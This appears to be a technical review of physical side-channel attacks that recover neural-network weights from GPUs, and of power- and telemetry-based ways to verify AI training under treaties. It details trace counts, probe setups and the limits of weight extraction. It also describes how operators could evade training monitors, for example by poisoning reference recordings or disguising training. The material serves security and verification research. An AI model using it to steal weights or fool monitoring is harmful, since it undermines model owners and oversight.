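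If the power draw of 16 multipliers varied independently and by equal amounts, the 15 that the attacker isn't targeting would together produce 15 times as much variance as the target. Correlation power analysis can work at low signal-to-noise ratios if the attacker has enough traces, so 16 multipliers is not a hard limit. But Brosch and colleagues argue that for highly parallel chips, an attacker needs a probe that measures a small region of the chip instead of its total power.

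### BarraCUDA on edge GPUs

Batina and colleagues used this method on microcontrollers. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extended it to GPUs in *BarraCUDA* (2023). They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as robots and cameras: the Jetson Nano, whose GPU has 128 cores, and the Jetson Orin Nano, whose GPU has 1,024.

The researchers targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image network with millions of weights. They removed the heatsinks and placed a near-field probe among the capacitors next to each chip. They took 10 billion readings a second and found that they needed at least 5 billion a second to see any sign of the weights.

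On the Jetson Nano, the network used 16-bit weights, which left about 35,000 candidate values to test for each one. Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. Recording the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two because the GPU's timing varies from run to run. Each weight then took six minutes of computing. At that rate, a million weights would take about 11 years on one computer, although an attacker could divide the work among many.

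The Orin Nano used 8-bit weights, which have only 256 possible values each. A weight took 300,000 traces to recover on average, and some took up to 3 million. The attack did not get past the first layer. In later layers, the GPU adds four products to the total in a single instruction, so the attacker would have to guess four weights at once, with 4.3 billion possible combinations. An attacker who can make three of the four inputs zero can still guess one weight at a time, but it is unclear how well that would work in deeper layers.

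Processing 16 pictures at a time instead of one raised the number of traces needed to only about 500,000. Large batches may therefore offer little protection, at least on a small GPU that can run only so many calculations at once.

The attacker needed to know the architecture and the inputs, and to have an identical board for profiling. They also had to work out the order in which the GPU adds the products from Nvidia's compiled software. The network had random, untrained weights. Horvath and colleagues expect that the attack would extend to data-center GPUs with more resources, perhaps including several probes to cover the whole chip, but they did not test this.

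### Kraken on Tensor Cores

Newer networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU designed to multiply matrices. In *Kraken*, which also recorded a language model from a metre away, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores with a near-field probe. They decided where to put the probe by photographing the chip's internal structure in infrared light, which passes through silicon.

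*Kraken* also improved the prediction of the chip's power. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and the threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs. *BarraCUDA* predicted the bit flips caused by one thread and treated the rest as noise, whereas *Kraken* added up the predicted flips for all 16 sums that used the weight at the same moment. *Kraken* could also combine several moments in the same trace, because a kernel uses each weight again at every position in the image.

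The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number of traces to about 10,000.

This is a large improvement on the millions of traces that some weights needed in *BarraCUDA*, and the GPU's clock was faster. But the attacker still chose the inputs, setting three out of every four to zero so that each sum depended on one weight. This would not work on a language model, because the attacker can't set the numbers that represent each token to zero. An attacker would instead have to target individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. Horvath and colleagues describe extracting a full model as challenging, largely because of the computing needed for every weight.

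### Simulating an observer with perfect measurements

Both GPU studies stopped after one or two layers. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues reported simulations of an attacker trying to recover every layer of a trained network. The attacker knows the architecture and the inputs, and measures the number of bit flips for each running total without noise. The attacker then recovers the weights in order, using earlier results to calculate later ones.

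| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 | Exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 | Attack failed at 200,000 |

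The attack on AES in this table recovered the key exactly, while a copy of a network only had to classify pictures as well as the original to count as a success. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

The number of traces needed seems to depend much more on a network's depth than on its number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has nearly twice as many layers and needs more than ten times as many traces. Deeper layers within VGG-11 also needed more traces, rising from 500 for the second layer to 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Computing is also a constraint, since one attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

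With perfect measurements, the attack can pick a wrong weight only if that weight predicts the same flips as the right one in every trace. Qaiss and colleagues found two main reasons this happens so often in neural networks.

### Rounding makes different weights look the same

The simulated networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about three significant digits. Representable numbers are 0.00048828125 apart between 0.5 and 1, and 0.0078125 apart between 8 and 16.

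Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.5 or the next possible value, 0.50048828125. The exact new totals would be 8.5 and 8.50048828125. The chip can't store the second number, so it rounds that total to 8.5. The register then holds the same bits in both cases, so the attacker can't tell the two weights apart even with a perfect measurement.

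With a larger input of 12, a weight of 0.5 gives a total of 14, while the slightly larger weight gives 14.0078125 after rounding. The attacker can distinguish the weights if at least some traces contain such an input.

Two neighbouring values of a weight become less likely to give different totals as the chip adds more products, because the running total tends to grow and the chip rounds it more coarsely. At the second weight in a kernel, neighbouring values gave the same total for about half of the inputs. At later positions, the share approached 100%. Ciphers don't have this problem because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, and their designers make sure that a small change in the key affects many bits.

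### Deeper layers process less varied data

Correlation power analysis also needs inputs that vary. If every run in the toy example gave the neuron an input of 3, weights of 1, 2, 4 and 5 would all predict two flips every time, so the attacker would have no variation in the predictions to correlate with the power.

Similarly, the values inside an image classifier become less varied from layer to layer, because the classifier is meant to discard the details that distinguish one picture of a dog from another. ReLU also turns many of these values into zeros. If a weight's input is zero for every picture the attacker tries, the weight never affects the running total. The attacker can't recover that weight, but doesn't need it to copy how the network handles those pictures.

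The attacker can partly compensate by choosing suitable inputs. Qaiss and colleagues found that real pictures worked much better than the random ones often used in earlier studies, because real pictures produced more variety in the deeper layers. They also searched for the position in the picture where each kernel weight received the most varied inputs. Without this search, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

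Their results also suggest that networks with random weights are poor test cases. In one such network, the values grew too large for the 16-bit format by the fourth layer, and in another they shrank towards zero. The attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards in both, but it recovered weights from much deeper layers in a trained network of the same design.

### Adding realistic noise

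Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to their measurements of the eight-layer network. When the noise had a standard deviation of four bit flips, they needed about 200,000 traces to produce a working copy, instead of 5,000. At eight bit flips they needed about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were not enough.

Noise on a real GPU is much higher. To estimate it, the researchers simulated the *BarraCUDA* experiment and adjusted the noise until the attack's success matched the published results. This gave a standard deviation of about 850 bit flips, far more than the 16 bits that a 16-bit register can flip at once. An attacker would have to average about 720,000 recordings of the same input to reduce the standard deviation to one flip.

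The match also depended on assumptions that favored the attacker. The simulated network had random weights, and the attacker always used the true values of earlier weights, even after getting them wrong. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of those tested in the second. When Qaiss and colleagues used a trained EfficientNet-B0 and let errors carry forward, they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer and 1.74% of the second from the same number of traces. Recovering the first layer alone would therefore take well over ten million traces.

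The noise estimate comes from one experiment, so it doesn't set a limit on what better equipment could do. The simulation also used only one image position for each weight, while *Kraken* combined several signals from the same trace. An attacker who combined signals this way could probably recover weights with fewer traces than the simulation suggests, though there is no evidence yet that this would be enough for the deeper layers.

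### Approximate copies and better methods

Many attackers would be satisfied with an approximate copy. The rounding that makes two weights hard to distinguish also often makes them produce the same result, so choosing the wrong one may do little harm. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals matched the originals again within a few steps. ReLU also removes an error if the right and wrong values are both negative.

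An approximate copy can also help an attacker fool the original network. Images designed to fool a copy made from 5,000 noise-free traces worked about as well against the original as images designed using the original's exact weights. An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can keep those and train the rest. This took fewer labelled images than training a whole network from scratch.

Better statistical methods may also reduce the number of traces needed. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (*Guess My Weight*, October 2026) recovered the exact value of a 32-bit weight on a microcontroller. They first recorded 50,000 runs with known weights to learn how the power varied with the number of ones in the product. For the unknown weight, they then chose the guess that made the measured power most probable. This found the exact value in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263.

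This was a much easier target than a GPU. The processor ran at 7.37 megahertz, and the researchers used the same board for profiling and for the attack. They recovered only the first weight of a network with 12 neurons after the input layer. For that weight, the running total starts at zero, so adding the product causes no rounding, and the attacker chooses the input directly. The method could still be useful for later weights, but rounding and unvaried data would cause the same problems there.

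An attacker can also calculate the weights from a network's answers to carefully chosen inputs. Qaiss and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Coqueret and colleagues that combines this method with electromagnetic measurements. The probe only has to detect whether each ReLU returned zero, which should be easier than detecting the value of a weight. But existing attacks of this kind mostly work on small or simple networks that use very precise numbers, typically 64 bits each.

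Qaiss and colleagues think that practical attacks on full models will need new techniques, not just cleaner measurements and more traces. They say that networks with whole-number weights might be easier to attack because these weights avoid floating-point rounding, but they did not study such networks.

### How this compares with recovering an architecture

The evidence that physical signals reveal weights is much weaker than the evidence that they reveal architectures. Maia and colleagues often recovered a network's exact layer sequence by measuring a GPU's power cable 47,000 times a second, and Gao and colleagues needed only one trace from a much slower counter. The attacks on GPU weights used a probe beside the chip that took billions of readings a second, and they usually relied on hundreds of thousands of traces or more.

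Qaiss and colleagues know of no physical side-channel attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device. Zhu and colleagues copied complete networks, but they read the weights directly from an unencrypted link. Future attacks may well do better, but correlation power analysis requires the attacker to know the architecture first, so keeping the architecture out of a trace would also make the weights harder to recover.

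## Trial measurements for treaty verification on a single GPU

In 2026, several researchers measured GPUs as an inspector might, to find out whether a GPU was training a model, or whether it was running the work its operator had declared. They did not try to recover the model's architecture, but their recordings resemble those used in attacks that do, so they may contain more than an inspector needs to know.

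### Telling training from inference by supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the current supplying one H200 GPU. The recordings covered 17 published language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

The trial recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning continues training all of a published model's weights, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of added weights, and gradient accumulation processes several batches before each update. There were ten recordings of each kind. The inference runs processed prompts without generating text, so the GPU did much the same work as in the forward pass of training.

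The researchers reduced each recording to 30 numbers, none of which depends on the signal's absolute strength. Most describe how the signal is spread across frequencies. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, then classified the work as AI training, AI inference or not AI. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

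The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in the signal during the optimizer update. The signal is also weak when the GPU is idle, but high-frequency noise dominates it then, whereas most of the signal during an update is below 10 kilohertz. Inference has no optimizer update, so one such low-frequency dip is good evidence of training, whatever the model.

The 97% may not carry over to other recordings. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of the classifier from the published data and applied them to new recordings from an H200. One version labelled 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training, and the other, built using recordings of disguised training as well, labelled all of them that way. Kimpson's equipment and software differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, which may explain some of these errors.

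### Why fewer readings changed little

Frequencies above 20 kilohertz made up less than 0.5% of the signal's power during inference and the forward and backward passes, and about 1.5% during updates. Gargiulo and Kulp could therefore discard most of their readings without losing much accuracy:

| Readings per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% |
| 1,221,000 | 95.8% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
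| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

The last row keeps one reading in 256. Accuracy is slightly higher there than in the row above, so differences of two or three percentage points may be mostly chance.

The thinned recordings might still reveal an architecture. They capture frequencies up to about 19 kilohertz, which is most of the range that Maia and colleagues captured in their attack on GPU power cables. They took 47,000 readings a second, enough to capture frequencies up to 23.5 kilohertz.

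The number of readings per layer also suggests that the sampling rate alone would not hide a layer's attention and feed-forward steps. One of the 17 models, Qwen3-14B, has 40 layers. With gradient accumulation, its training cycle took 1.24 seconds and contained two forward passes, two backward passes and an update. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each forward pass probably lasted about 0.2 seconds, or 5 milliseconds per layer. At 38,000 readings a second, that is about 200 readings per layer, compared with the 128 that Maia and colleagues' classifier used at a time. The attention and feed-forward steps would have to share those 200 readings, however, and nobody has shown that they look different in an H200's supply current.

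Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 hertz. This suggests that a much slower meter could still detect training, though they did not test slower rates.

### What the update could disclose about a model's size

The dip that identifies training may also show roughly how many weights the GPU is training. If memory speed limits the update, the dip's length depends on how much data the GPU has to move. Gargiulo and Kulp note that LoRA, which changes far fewer weights, produces a shorter dip.

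For example, suppose an update moves 20 bytes per weight, and the GPU's memory can transfer 4 trillion bytes a second. A 70-millisecond dip would then mean that the GPU moved 280 billion bytes, so it was updating about 14 billion weights. The inspector would need to know which optimizer the operator used and how many bytes it stores per weight. If the operator had split the model across several GPUs, the dip would reflect only one GPU's share. Gargiulo and Kulp did not try to estimate model size this way.

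The length of the whole training cycle is a weaker clue, because it also depends on batch size and software efficiency. Qwen3-14B and OLMo 2 13B both took 1.24 seconds per cycle with gradient accumulation, although Qwen3-14B processed twice as many examples.

### Detecting training from the GPU's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training without a probe. They read nine of the GPU's counters once a second:

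- power, temperature and two clock speeds
- how busy the processor and memory were, and how much memory was in use
- the data sent and received over PCIe

The researchers made about 1,400 recordings on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center accelerator. A random forest distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy using 30 seconds of readings at a time, and did almost as well with five seconds. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was over 99% accurate on undisguised workloads.

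Rahman and Tajdari think that energy use will remain a useful sign of training. Training a model on a given amount of text should take about three times as much energy as running it on the same text, because of the backward pass. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

Detection fell in some tests when the researchers disguised training as other work, in the worst case to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study.

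### Why an inspector would have to trust these readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents the operator from tampering with telemetry. The hardware would need to read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter, sign each message so that the operator cannot forge or replay it, and check that the monitoring software is genuine. Without this last check, the operator could install a version that labels every workload as inference.

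An outside meter can check one of the nine counters, the GPU's power reading. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and found that, during ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for every extra watt the GPU reported. The researchers controlled the computer, so this shows only that the counter is reasonably accurate when nobody interferes with it. A smart plug can't check how much memory is in use or how much data crosses PCIe.

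### What the counters could disclose

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never accesses the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters, but someone could still infer part of the model's design from the readings.

Memory use is the most obvious example. A model with 14 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 28 gigabytes. During inference, the GPU also stores intermediate results, so the memory in use gives an upper limit on the model's size. Software that serves language models often reserves most of the memory in advance, which would make this limit uninformative. But the weights usually have to cross PCIe when the server loads the model, so the total traffic during loading would give another estimate. A current probe on the supply cable measures neither memory use nor PCIe traffic.

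The design of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also suggests that the readings differ from model to model. They removed the absolute levels of memory use, power and clock speed from the stage that separates training from inference, partly to keep that stage from learning the levels of the particular models they had tested. Chaudhuri and colleagues used only power and temperature, read seven times a second, to recognise models from a list.

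Someone with these readings could therefore estimate a model's size or recognise a model they had recorded before. Recovering the sequence of layers would be much harder, because Qwen3-14B could complete several forward passes between readings.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* used a GPU's power telemetry from training Llama language models to define what normal training looks like. Training runs of Qwen models were close to this pattern, those of ResNet-50, an image network, were further away, and BERT was near the boundary. The telemetry thus gave some indication of the type of network, but this check did not separate Llama from Qwen, whose designs are similar.

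### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

The classifiers above learn from examples of training. Kimpson instead tested a signature check, which compares the current a GPU draws with earlier recordings of its operator's declared work. Any mismatch raises an alarm, so the inspector does not have to anticipate how an operator might hide training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 GPU. The declared work was generating text (decode), reading prompts (prefill) and idling. The monitor divided the current into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers. An algorithm called an isolation forest then scored each window by how easily a few random cuts would separate it from the recordings of declared work. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings, so that 5% of their windows scored above it. To limit false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm only when three out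 of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to hide. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 short periods of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds.

It also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for about 8.4 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. It raised no alarms during text generation, but with so little data, the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. The test day included no prefill. A data center with thousands of GPUs would need a much lower alarm rate than these data can establish.

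The monitor can also raise an alarm when the GPU isn't training. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. The inspector would have to investigate, possibly by looking at the operator's software, so false alarms could take up the operator's time and reveal some of its secrets.

### Why every declared workload must be in the archive

When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the check flagged every window of prefill. The inspector therefore needs a recording of each kind of work that the operator declares, though a single detector can be trained on all of them.

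If a type of work is missing from the detector's training recordings, the gap is fairly easy to notice when it causes constant alarms. It is more dangerous when it affects only the threshold. In one test, Kimpson trained the detector only on decode recordings but set the threshold using both decode and idle recordings. The idle windows scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores for hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 periods of training and raised no false alarms.

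An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately by training a model while the inspector makes the reference recordings. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, and the check stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. The inspector would need to be sure that no training took place during the recordings. Kimpson also recommends occasionally running known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible, to test that the monitor still responds.

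The recordings should also cover several days. References made from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of the remaining windows from the same run.

These requirements could make the archive large. If an operator serves 20 models and the inspector records prefill and decode for each on three separate days, the archive would hold 120 recordings, before counting different request patterns or types of GPU. Kimpson tested one small model and did not study how the archive would grow.

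### Why the archive is itself sensitive

Attackers usually have to make their own profiling recordings, but an inspector's archive would already contain labelled recordings of the operator's models, possibly including unpublished ones, running on the operator's hardware.

Because the labels would name each workload but not its layers, the archive would be most useful for recognising models. Someone who obtained it could compare it with later traces and might learn which models the operator was running, when, and how heavily customers used them. The operator would also have to supply a new recording for each new model, which could reveal the model's existence before its release.

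The recordings could also help someone reconstruct an architecture. The attacker would still have to profile known networks to learn what different layers look like. But each archive recording would contain a single identified workload that repeats for several minutes with nothing else running on the GPU, which is close to the conditions in which the laboratory attacks worked best. If the inputs and timing were similar enough across repetitions, the attacker could also average the repetitions to reduce noise.

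Kimpson compares the reference to the templates proposed for verifying nuclear warheads, and stresses that it is hard to show a template is authentic. For a neural network, an inspector might want to see the software that runs during the recording, to be confident it is what the operator claims. Seeing the software could reveal the architecture more directly than the trace would.

The same conflict arises when an inspector wants to measure how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 GPUs and found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out more hidden computation than the GPU's entire capacity at the declared precision. With the most favorable additional information, including the ability to re-run the declared work, the limit fell to about 6% of the GPU's capacity. But re-running the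 work requires the operator's code and usually the model itself, so the architecture would stay secret only if the inspector never had direct access to the computer used for the re-run.

### What the public recordings could still show

None of the supply-current studies tested whether the recordings identify the model or its layers. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings labeled by model, so other researchers could run part of this test without buying a GPU. Nobody appears to have published such a test yet.

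The simplest test would be to train a classifier on some of the ten recordings for each model and workload, then use it to identify the model in the rest. Random guessing among the 17 models would be right about 6% of the time. A classifier would probably do far better, given how well earlier studies recognised networks from readings taken at much lower rates. However, it might recognise the settings instead of the architecture. Thirteen of the models normally used a batch size of 8, three used 4 and only one, StarCoder2 15B, used 2, so a classifier could pick out StarCoder2 by its batch size alone.

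In a harder test, researchers would hide some of the models and try to infer their number of layers or their width. Seventeen models are probably too few to learn this from scratch, since Maia and colleagues trained their attack on 500 networks and Gao and colleagues used 10,000. Researchers could instead look for a pattern that repeats once per layer and check the count against the number of layers the developers publish. Kimpson's public recordings all come from one model, so they can't be used to distinguish models, but researchers could search them for signs of its eight layers.

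*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, more varied dataset with slower readings. It contains power recordings from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on several types of Nvidia GPU, labelled with the model, batch size, text length and other settings. It has about ten readings a second for each GPU, which is too slow to show individual layers of most models. The dataset could still help separate the effect of the model from the effect of its settings.

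Their first results suggest that this separation may be difficult. Larger models, larger batches and longer texts all increased power until the GPU approached its limit, after which extra work mainly took more time. A fully loaded GPU might therefore draw about the same power for two different models. Timing could still help tell them apart, but it also depends on how the operator runs them. In the fine-tuning recordings, for example, power fell each time the software paused to save a copy of the model, so a trace could show how often the operator saves copies.

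The single-GPU recordings may also be more detailed than any that a real agreement would allow. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect that inspectors will rarely be able to put a probe on each GPU. They expect inspectors will more likely have meters at the rack or the facility's supply that take about ten readings a second.

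## Rack and facility meters in observation and simulation

A large data center can hold tens of thousands of accelerators. When they share one meter, differences between them mostly cancel out, and the trace mainly shows what they all do at the same time. Training stands out because every accelerator in a run must wait for the others before each update.

### What adds up and what cancels out

Suppose 10,000 GPUs each vary in power by 300 watts. If they all rise and fall together, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, the total typically varies by only 300 × √10,000 watts, or 30 kilowatts. Synchronized changes are therefore 100 times larger at the shared meter, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of GPUs.

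Rack and facility meters are unlikely to show the power changes from one layer to the next. Operators often split a model across GPUs, so different GPUs may be working on different layers at any moment. Even if they all ran the same layer at once, the power supplies would blur the changes. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of load models, reports that power supplies slow changes at the facility level to roughly 50 milliseconds. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, each layer of Qwen3-14B probably took about 5 milliseconds in a forward pass, so about ten layers would fit into that time.

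Other equipment can weaken slower changes too. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that energy buffers in the racks, backup power systems and batteries can all reduce fluctuations between the chip and the grid. At the efficiency they assume, cooling and electrical losses account for about 9% to 17% of a facility's energy, but cooling usually changes too slowly to hide a cycle that repeats every second or so.

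### Power swings in real training runs

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes a power trace from a large training run on racks of Nvidia H100 GPUs. The team reports that a GPU draws close to its rated power while computing and can drop almost to idle while it exchanges gradients. Depending on the size of the run, these drops can occur at least once a second or only once every tens of seconds. Most of the fluctuation in the trace was between 0.2 and 3 hertz. The swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs and can reach tens of megawatts in one data center.

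Sources differ on how far the power falls. Mughees and colleagues say that a facility can drop from nearly full power to an idle level of 20% to 25% within seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training with an average drop of 30%. Part of the difference may come from software that keeps computing while it exchanges gradients, which makes the drop smaller.

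Uncertainty about how far each GPU's power falls makes it hard to calculate the number of GPUs in a run from the size of its power swings. Suppose an inspector measures a swing of 6 megawatts and knows that each GPU is rated at 700 watts. If each GPU's power falls by 30% of its rating, the run uses about 28,600 GPUs. If it falls by 75%, the run uses about 11,400.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured smaller training jobs on up to 16 servers, each with four H100 GPUs. They took ten readings a second from the chips' own counters. The standard deviation of the power rose in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when the servers work in step. When all 16 servers were training an image generator, total power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, against a rated maximum of 56.

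The widest of these swings occurred when the software paused training to generate test images, so they mostly reflect how the developers evaluated the model. A rack meter could reveal when these evaluations ran. Vercellino and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, whose power trace looked quite different, and they suggest that a model's architecture may affect a facility's load. But the two jobs also differed in their evaluations and training settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

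Large training runs can be visible from outside the data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a utility that supplies many data centers in Virginia. The measurements showed an oscillation at about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for a grid stability problem. The review presents it as an example of the periodic demand that AI training creates.

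Such power swings can damage generators if they match a natural frequency of the equipment, so utilities have begun to restrict them. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits a facility's fluctuations to 10 megawatts at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 hertz and to 2.5 megawatts from 5 to 55 hertz. Operators may therefore smooth their power draw for reasons unrelated to inspections, and this would also weaken the inspector's signal.

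The trace may also contain faster fluctuations. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz during the high-power part of some training cycles. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes fast oscillations to GPUs that fall behind, gaps in the schedule when a model's layers are split across GPUs, and waits for communication. These fluctuations might therefore reveal something about how the operator divides work among GPUs. A meter that takes ten readings a second would be too slow to resolve them.

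### How inference differs

Servers that answer users' requests don't have to wait for each other. Vercellino and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on one server and varied the request rate. Power rose with the rate but levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests a second. Beyond that, extra requests mostly lengthened the wait for answers, so power was no longer a good measure of demand.

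Different servers also peak at different times. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements by Patel et al. from cloud data centers, where training left only about 3% of the maximum power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. Training left less power unused because its GPUs peaked together.

Over hours and days, the power used for inference follows user demand. Vercellino and colleagues used request patterns published by Microsoft to simulate a year of power use at a 1-megawatt inference data center, minute by minute. Power rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends, although the daily pattern was weaker when the servers were busy most of the time. One-minute readings would be far too slow to show a training cadence, but they could reveal customer demand. Vercellino and colleagues say that large cloud companies rarely publish their facilities' loads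 because they consider the data commercially sensitive.

### Following a cadence that drifts

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether an inspector could use a facility meter to detect a large training run that the operator had declared as inference. They had no measurements from a suitable facility, so they simulated a facility's power draw. They simulated the training runs with Ko and Zhu's model, in which power rises and falls 0.5 to 1.5 times a second and is high for 55% to 80% of each cycle.

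Half of the simulated traces contained one large training run, which accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. In the other half, inference replaced the large run. Both kinds of trace also contained eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the inspector had to recognise the large run among other regular signals.

A perfectly regular cycle would produce a narrow peak in the trace's frequency spectrum. But a real run's cadence drifts, because each step takes as long as the slowest GPU needs, and overheating or network congestion can slow a GPU for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a peak as it moves:

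- It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz.
- It compares each frequency's strength with the median for that frame, so that a general rise in power doesn't look like a training cycle.
- It finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump between frequencies.
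- It raises an alarm if the path's average score is above a threshold that only 1% of the traces without a large training run exceed.

When the operator did not try to hide training, this method detected at least 96% of runs. It found all of them when the cadence's typical drift was 0.4 hertz or less, and 96% when it was 1.5 hertz. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 hertz.

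The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute trace. With 288 traces a day, an honest operator would face about three false alarms a day if the inspector acted on every flagged trace. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines evidence from successive traces. It raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

### The slowest meter that works

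The method detected nearly every run when the meter took at least two readings a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second and was no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

At two readings a second, aliasing makes a cadence of 1.3 hertz appear at 0.7 hertz. The method only needs a clear peak, so it still detects the run, but the inspector can't tell whether the true cadence is 0.7 or 1.3 hertz. If the meter filtered out the faster cadences before taking readings, it would need about 3.4 readings a second, which is twice the highest frequency in the search range.

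The averaging time also matters. If a swing has a frequency of f hertz and the meter averages over a window of τ seconds, the fraction of the swing that remains is

|H(f)| = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

With a cadence of 1 hertz and a window of 1 second, this is |sin(π)/π|, which is zero. The meter averages over exactly one cycle, so every reading is the same. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and then 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds. Any one-second window contains 0.7 seconds at the higher level and 0.3 seconds at the lower, so the average is always 91 megawatts. With a half-second window, the readings would range from 82 to 100 megawatts, and the cycle would still be visible.

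The formula gives these results for other cadences:

| Averaging window | Swing remaining at 0.5 hertz | At 1 hertz | At 1.5 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% |

In the simulations, the method still detected 94% of runs with a half-second averaging window and 20 readings a second. With a one-second window, it detected only 32%, however often the meter took readings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend at least two readings a second and an averaging window of no more than half a second.

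A meter that only just meets this standard would remove almost all detail about layers. A pattern that repeats every 5 milliseconds has a frequency of 200 hertz, and averaging it over a half-second window leaves at most 1/(π × 200 × 0.5), or 0.3%, of its original amplitude. The power supplies may smooth it further.

### How much depends on the simulation

All of these detection results come from synthetic traces. Ko and Zhu chose their model's settings using published measurements, but they say measurements from the newest data centers are not public. Kimpson and colleagues created the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real traces. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than in the model, the false-alarm rate could be much higher.

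The simulations also normally assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the swings on unchanged. When Kimpson and colleagues added equipment that removed at least 90% of the signal at a frequency between 1 and 1.2 hertz, the method detected only 45% to 63% of runs. Removing half of the signal made almost no difference.

Some real training runs may also have steps too long for the method, as tested, to detect. Its search range covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, which would include the 2.5-second cycle in Dominion's record. But *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers steps of one to ten seconds, and Choukse and colleagues report cycles of tens of seconds. A five-second step repeats at 0.2 hertz, below the search range, though weaker peaks at multiples of that frequency might still raise an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues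 say the inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

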